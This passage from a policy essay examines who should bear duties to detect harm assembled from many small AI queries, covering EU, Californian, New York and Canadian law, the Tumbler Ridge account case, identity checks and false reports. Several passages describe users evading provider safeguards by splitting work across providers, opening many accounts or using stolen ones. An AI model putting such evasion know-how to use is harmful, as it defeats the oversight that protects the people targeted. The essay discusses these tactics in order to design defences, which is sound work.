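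A shared body could combine signals that mean little separately. In the earlier worked example, 51 linked queries raised the chance that an account was harmful to about even. If the user divided them among four providers, each would see about 13 and put the chance at about 1 in 940. Without sharing any text, each provider could tell the body the factor by which its own queries had raised the odds, and the body could multiply the starting odds by all four factors to get back to about even. This would work only if the body knew that the four accounts belonged to the same customer, so pooling signals depends on somebody having checked identities.

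| Who has the duty | What it would catch | What it would miss | Who pays | Who loses privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Projects whose pieces make a recognisable whole | Neutral summaries, and traffic only the platform holds | The provider, then its customers | Every customer whose queries it keeps |
| User | The 20,000 files, if an inspector comes | Liars whom nobody inspects, and gangs abroad | The contractor and the agency | Businesses with large jobs, and people whose files an inspector reads |
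| Intermediary | The agency's name, false accounts and returning customers | A contractor with a real name and a plausible story | Platforms and resellers, then their customers | Everyone who has to prove their identity |
| Shared body | A suspicious job divided among providers | A job that no provider finds suspicious | Providers or taxpayers | Anyone whose bad record follows them to other providers |

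For surveillance, putting the duty on the user looks the most promising, supported by a platform that asks users whom their work is for. Hackers won't answer that question honestly, so duties to prevent hacking have to fall mainly on the provider.

### What the EU, California and New York require

None of the three best-known laws on advanced AI expressly requires a provider to compare a customer's queries or report a suspicious user to the police.

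The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring monitoring. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and inform the companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

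The duty to reduce risks is general enough to cover stateful monitoring. A voluntary 2025 code of practice, which helps providers show that they comply, lists monitoring inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A provider that has published reports about intruders who split up their work would struggle to argue that checking each query alone is an adequate safeguard against cyberattacks. Mass surveillance isn't one of the four risks, so the case for requiring stateful monitoring is weaker for the contractor's files. But the Act counts some breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, so a provider might have to report the files if it discovered them.

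The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, mainly where it classes the use as high-risk. A police force that profiles people during criminal investigations falls in this class, so it must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and register its use in a non-public part of an EU database. These rules resemble the user duty described above. But they don't cover national security work, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

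California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The contractor's 20,000 files would not qualify, partly because nobody could identify one query as the incident.

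New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Older laws do require companies to report certain users. US online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, a national clearing house, but don't have to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It is unclear whether answering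 queries through an API counts as hosting.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

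OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered whether it had broken the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral at the time.

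OpenAI had therefore already detected the account, had people review it and acted on what they found, which is most of what a monitoring duty would require. Of the three parts of accountability, only duty was missing. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, points out that no clear legal framework requires an AI company to alert the authorities at that stage, so each company decides for itself.

The letter also describes the attacker's second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users didn't find. OpenAI discovered it only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. If the company had known who owned each account, it could have connected the two earlier.

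OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, and that the company would refer the account under the new criteria. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, says the company's reviewers look at behaviour over time as well as the flagged text.

Judging the new criteria requires knowing how many harmless people OpenAI would refer to the police under them, not just whether this account deserved a referral, which is easy to say afterwards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in March to apply the new criteria to cases the company had flagged earlier, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. It would help settle the argument if OpenAI published how many extra referrals came from that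 review and what the police concluded about them.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and told reporters that OpenAI's promised changes were "cold comfort" to those affected (quoted in The Logic). Altman apologised to the town in April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). On 21 September the province and the local school board sued Altman and OpenAI. The case centres on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The suit brings eight claims under the law of California, where the Tarasoff decision on psychotherapists was made. British Columbia has a better argument than the surveillance victims would have, because OpenAI's staff had read some of the attacker's conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban.

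The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Even a regulator investigating eight deaths may have to go to court to find out what a provider knew.

### The rules that followed

As of early December, no Canadian law required an AI company to report a dangerous user. The federal government's main response is Bill C-34, which it introduced on 10 June. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists the duties the bill would place on chatbot services, including emergency measures for users in crisis.

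Canada's Bill C-34 relies on publication instead of a duty to report incidents, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Each service would file a public digital safety plan that must include its criteria for passing conversations to the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. A new Digital Safety Commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

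In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to go further and change the Criminal Code so that AI companies would face "a clear line to accountability". The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies. In *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026), law professor Robert Diab agrees that the code needs no change and thinks C-34 would help in court by establishing what AI companies must do. The bill is still in committee, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

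C-34 would do little about harm assembled from many small queries. It covers publicly accessible chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship, and its crisis rule applies only when a user reveals an intention. The contractor uses an API, has no conversation to interrupt and threatens nobody. The duty to report imminent violence that Eby and others have in mind wouldn't cover this case either.

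### Know-your-customer proposals

Most proposals for compulsory identity checks concern companies that rent out computing power, not those whose models answer queries. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

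In 2023, policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for narrower checks, applied only to customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, so that ordinary cloud customers would be unaffected. California's SB 1047 would have required such customers to give their identity and business purpose, and the owners of the computers to keep records for seven years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The November 2026 export rule requires some data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but only to enforce a limit on chips.

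A threshold based on training would miss the contractor, which trains nothing and whose queries use perhaps two chips. To cover the contractor, legislators would have to require checks on customers who send many queries. They could exempt casual users and start with business accounts above a certain volume, though any such cutoff would also cover ordinary businesses, such as firms that process invoices.

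What the platform checks matters more than the threshold for checking. A passport or a company registration number shows who opened the account. To find the agency, the platform would also have to ask who the customer is working for and what will happen to the results. The answers may be false, but an inspector can compare them with the customer's contracts.

Identity checks also raise the price of fraud. Suppose a false identity good enough to pass costs $50. Someone who needed 25,000 accounts, roughly the number Anthropic reported in its first accusation against Alibaba's operators, would pay $1.25 million. A large company could absorb that expense, but it would ruin many resellers. The contractor would avoid it, because it needs only one account and can open it in its own name.

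Checks do nothing about stolen accounts like the one in Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases, whose legitimate owner would have passed any check.

### How companies share warnings now

AI companies already share some warnings. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the fake grassroots posts in Kenya. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses in advanced models.

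Companies outside AI can have evidence that AI providers lack. A suspected Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) used Claude to build and run its attack tools, some of which reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft published a report on that delivery method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic described the group's use of Claude. Anthropic could see how the group worked with the model, while a security company is more likely to see the malicious software when it reaches a victim. A shared body that took signals only from AI providers would miss the evidence security companies hold.

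The present arrangement is voluntary, so a company that reports nothing breaks no rule. It also works better for some kinds of evidence than for others. Child-protection groups can share a digital fingerprint of a known abuse image so that every service can recognise that image. Security companies can do something similar with malicious software. Nobody can fingerprint a surveillance project, because another contractor would have different posts and could word the instruction differently. The most shareable facts about the contractor are its name, its client and the size of the job, but providers do not currently have to collect any of these.

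### Surveillance of honest users

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues in *The Safe Social Media Act* (2026) that a company can't reliably find every dangerous conversation without examining all of them. The group, which wants Parliament to reject Bill C-34, expects people to stop asking chatbots about crime, extremism or mental health if they think the police may read the conversation. Geist warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that the same logic would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

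OpenAI and other providers already run automated scans, so a legal duty would mainly change how long companies keep the records and who sees them. The duty could let a provider store scores instead of text, and it could require the police to get a warrant before reading anything. OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens life. A broad reporting duty would bypass this safeguard, because the company would hand over conversations without anyone asking a judge. The Justice Centre raises this objection to C-34, and it is stronger than the objection to scanning. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the protection against unreasonable searches among the main rights the bill engages.

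In the United States, the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches its own records by choice. But if the government orders the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence. This is one reason US law requires companies to report child abuse material they find but not to look for it. For aggregate harm, the same rule would give companies a reason not to look.

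Legislators could separate monitoring from reporting to the police. They could require a provider to monitor so that it can enforce its own rules, have a civil regulator inspect how well it does so, and require reports to the police only when danger is imminent. The provider would then have a reason to look, and most of what it found would never reach the police. An American court might still object to the compulsory monitoring if prosecutors later used the results.

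Geist's own proposal is to make companies publish their standards for contacting the police and the number of reports they make each year. This takes little effort and would provide figures that the present debate lacks. It wouldn't stop the contractor, whose work would never come close to meeting those standards.

### False accusation

A false report to the police can do far more damage than a wrongly blocked query, and most reports could be false even after human review. Suppose reviewers clear 99 percent of the 35,700 honest accounts that the Magnet detector would flag, and report 90 percent of the 75 harmful ones. They would report about 68 harmful accounts and 357 honest ones, so roughly five out of six reports would be about an innocent customer. For half the reports to be right, the reviewers would have to clear about 99.8 percent of the honest accounts.

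Errors can also grow as they pass from one system to another. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and the company receives a formal report, although the employee was only having a bad week. A shared body could make a similar error about a customer if it treated three providers' weak suspicions as independent when all three came from the same misunderstanding.

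A provider does best to match its response to the strength of the evidence. It can ask a customer with a suspicious history what the project is, and most honest customers will have an answer. It can then slow the account, suspend it and, in the few cases where someone is in danger, call the police. A California bill on companion chatbots would apply similar steps to people in crisis, using a simple form of stateful monitoring. According to a State Assembly analysis, the chatbot would have to show a warning the first time a user indicated an intent to harm themselves or someone else. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the messages in context.

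A shared body would also have to tell people what information it holds about them and correct its mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans someone, that person can go to another, but they may have nowhere to go if all the providers use the same list. Telling every suspect would also warn the guilty, so the body might have to delay some notices during an investigation.

### Large firms and competition law

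Monitoring has fixed costs, so it costs small providers more per account. If a detector and a review team cost $1 million a year, a provider with a million accounts pays $1 per account and one with 10,000 pays $100. Large providers could therefore welcome a duty to monitor that drives out smaller rivals.

Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties. For aggregate harm, this means users can avoid monitoring by moving to an exempt provider. The contractor needs only a model that can summarise posts, which many small providers offer. It would be better to give small providers a detector and trained reviewers, paid for by a levy on the industry, than to exempt them. They could also have lighter duties if they sell only models too weak to help an intruder, although this would not stop the contractor from using those models to summarise posts.

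Competition law is a problem for the shared body because rival companies that exchange information about customers and then all refuse to serve the same one can look like a cartel. The usual answer is to let them share facts but make each decide separately what to do. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by protecting companies from antitrust claims when they exchange signs of computer attacks, though Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. A similar law for AI would need clear limits, because the companies' strongest common interest is stopping distillation, and those they accuse of it are often competitors. Someone other than the accusers should run any body that judges those accusations.

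### Models that no provider can watch

Some users have already moved to open-weight models, which they run on their own computers, where no provider sees the queries. If watching hosted models only drives harmful users to open ones, honest customers lose their privacy without anyone being protected.

The strength of this objection depends on the task. Many freely available models can summarise a social media post, and the contractor could run one on a couple of rented chips, so for that job the objection is close to decisive against a duty on the provider. An intruder who wants the strongest hacking model has more to lose by switching, because the best open models are some months behind the best hosted ones. Running a large model well also takes money and skill, so some users will stay with hosted models. But open models keep improving, so monitoring may limit misuse of a dangerous ability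 only until someone publishes a model with the same ability.

Duties on the user don't have this weakness. If anyone who builds files on thousands of people must declare it and submit to inspection, the rule applies whether they use Claude, a model on their own machine or human clerks. The GDPR's impact assessment requirement already applies regardless of which model does the work. The files have to be stored somewhere, and an inspector with the power to enter an office can look for them. Inspectors can't use that power against a user in another country, so the provider is the only defence there for as long as the user needs its model.

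### Government users

A report about the contractor might go to the government whose agency ordered the files. The problem is clearer in authoritarian countries. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) says OpenAI has banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, and a duty to report those users to the local police would send the reports to the institution the users were linked to. A provider that works in many countries therefore can't simply follow a rule to inform the authorities wherever the user is.

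In a democracy, the report could go to a body outside the agency's control, such as a data protection regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee. The EU's register of police AI systems is a partial model, because certain authorities outside the police force can see it, though the public can't. The outside body needs the power to examine classified work, or agencies will move their most sensitive projects where it can't examine them. The EU's AI Act allows this because it exempts national security.

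Providers could also publish figures about government customers. OpenAI already counts government demands for its users' data, including 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. It could similarly publish how many government agencies and their contractors use its models to process information about large numbers of people. The count wouldn't identify anyone or reveal an investigation. To produce it, OpenAI would have to ask its customers whom they are working for, and contractors would have to name the agency.
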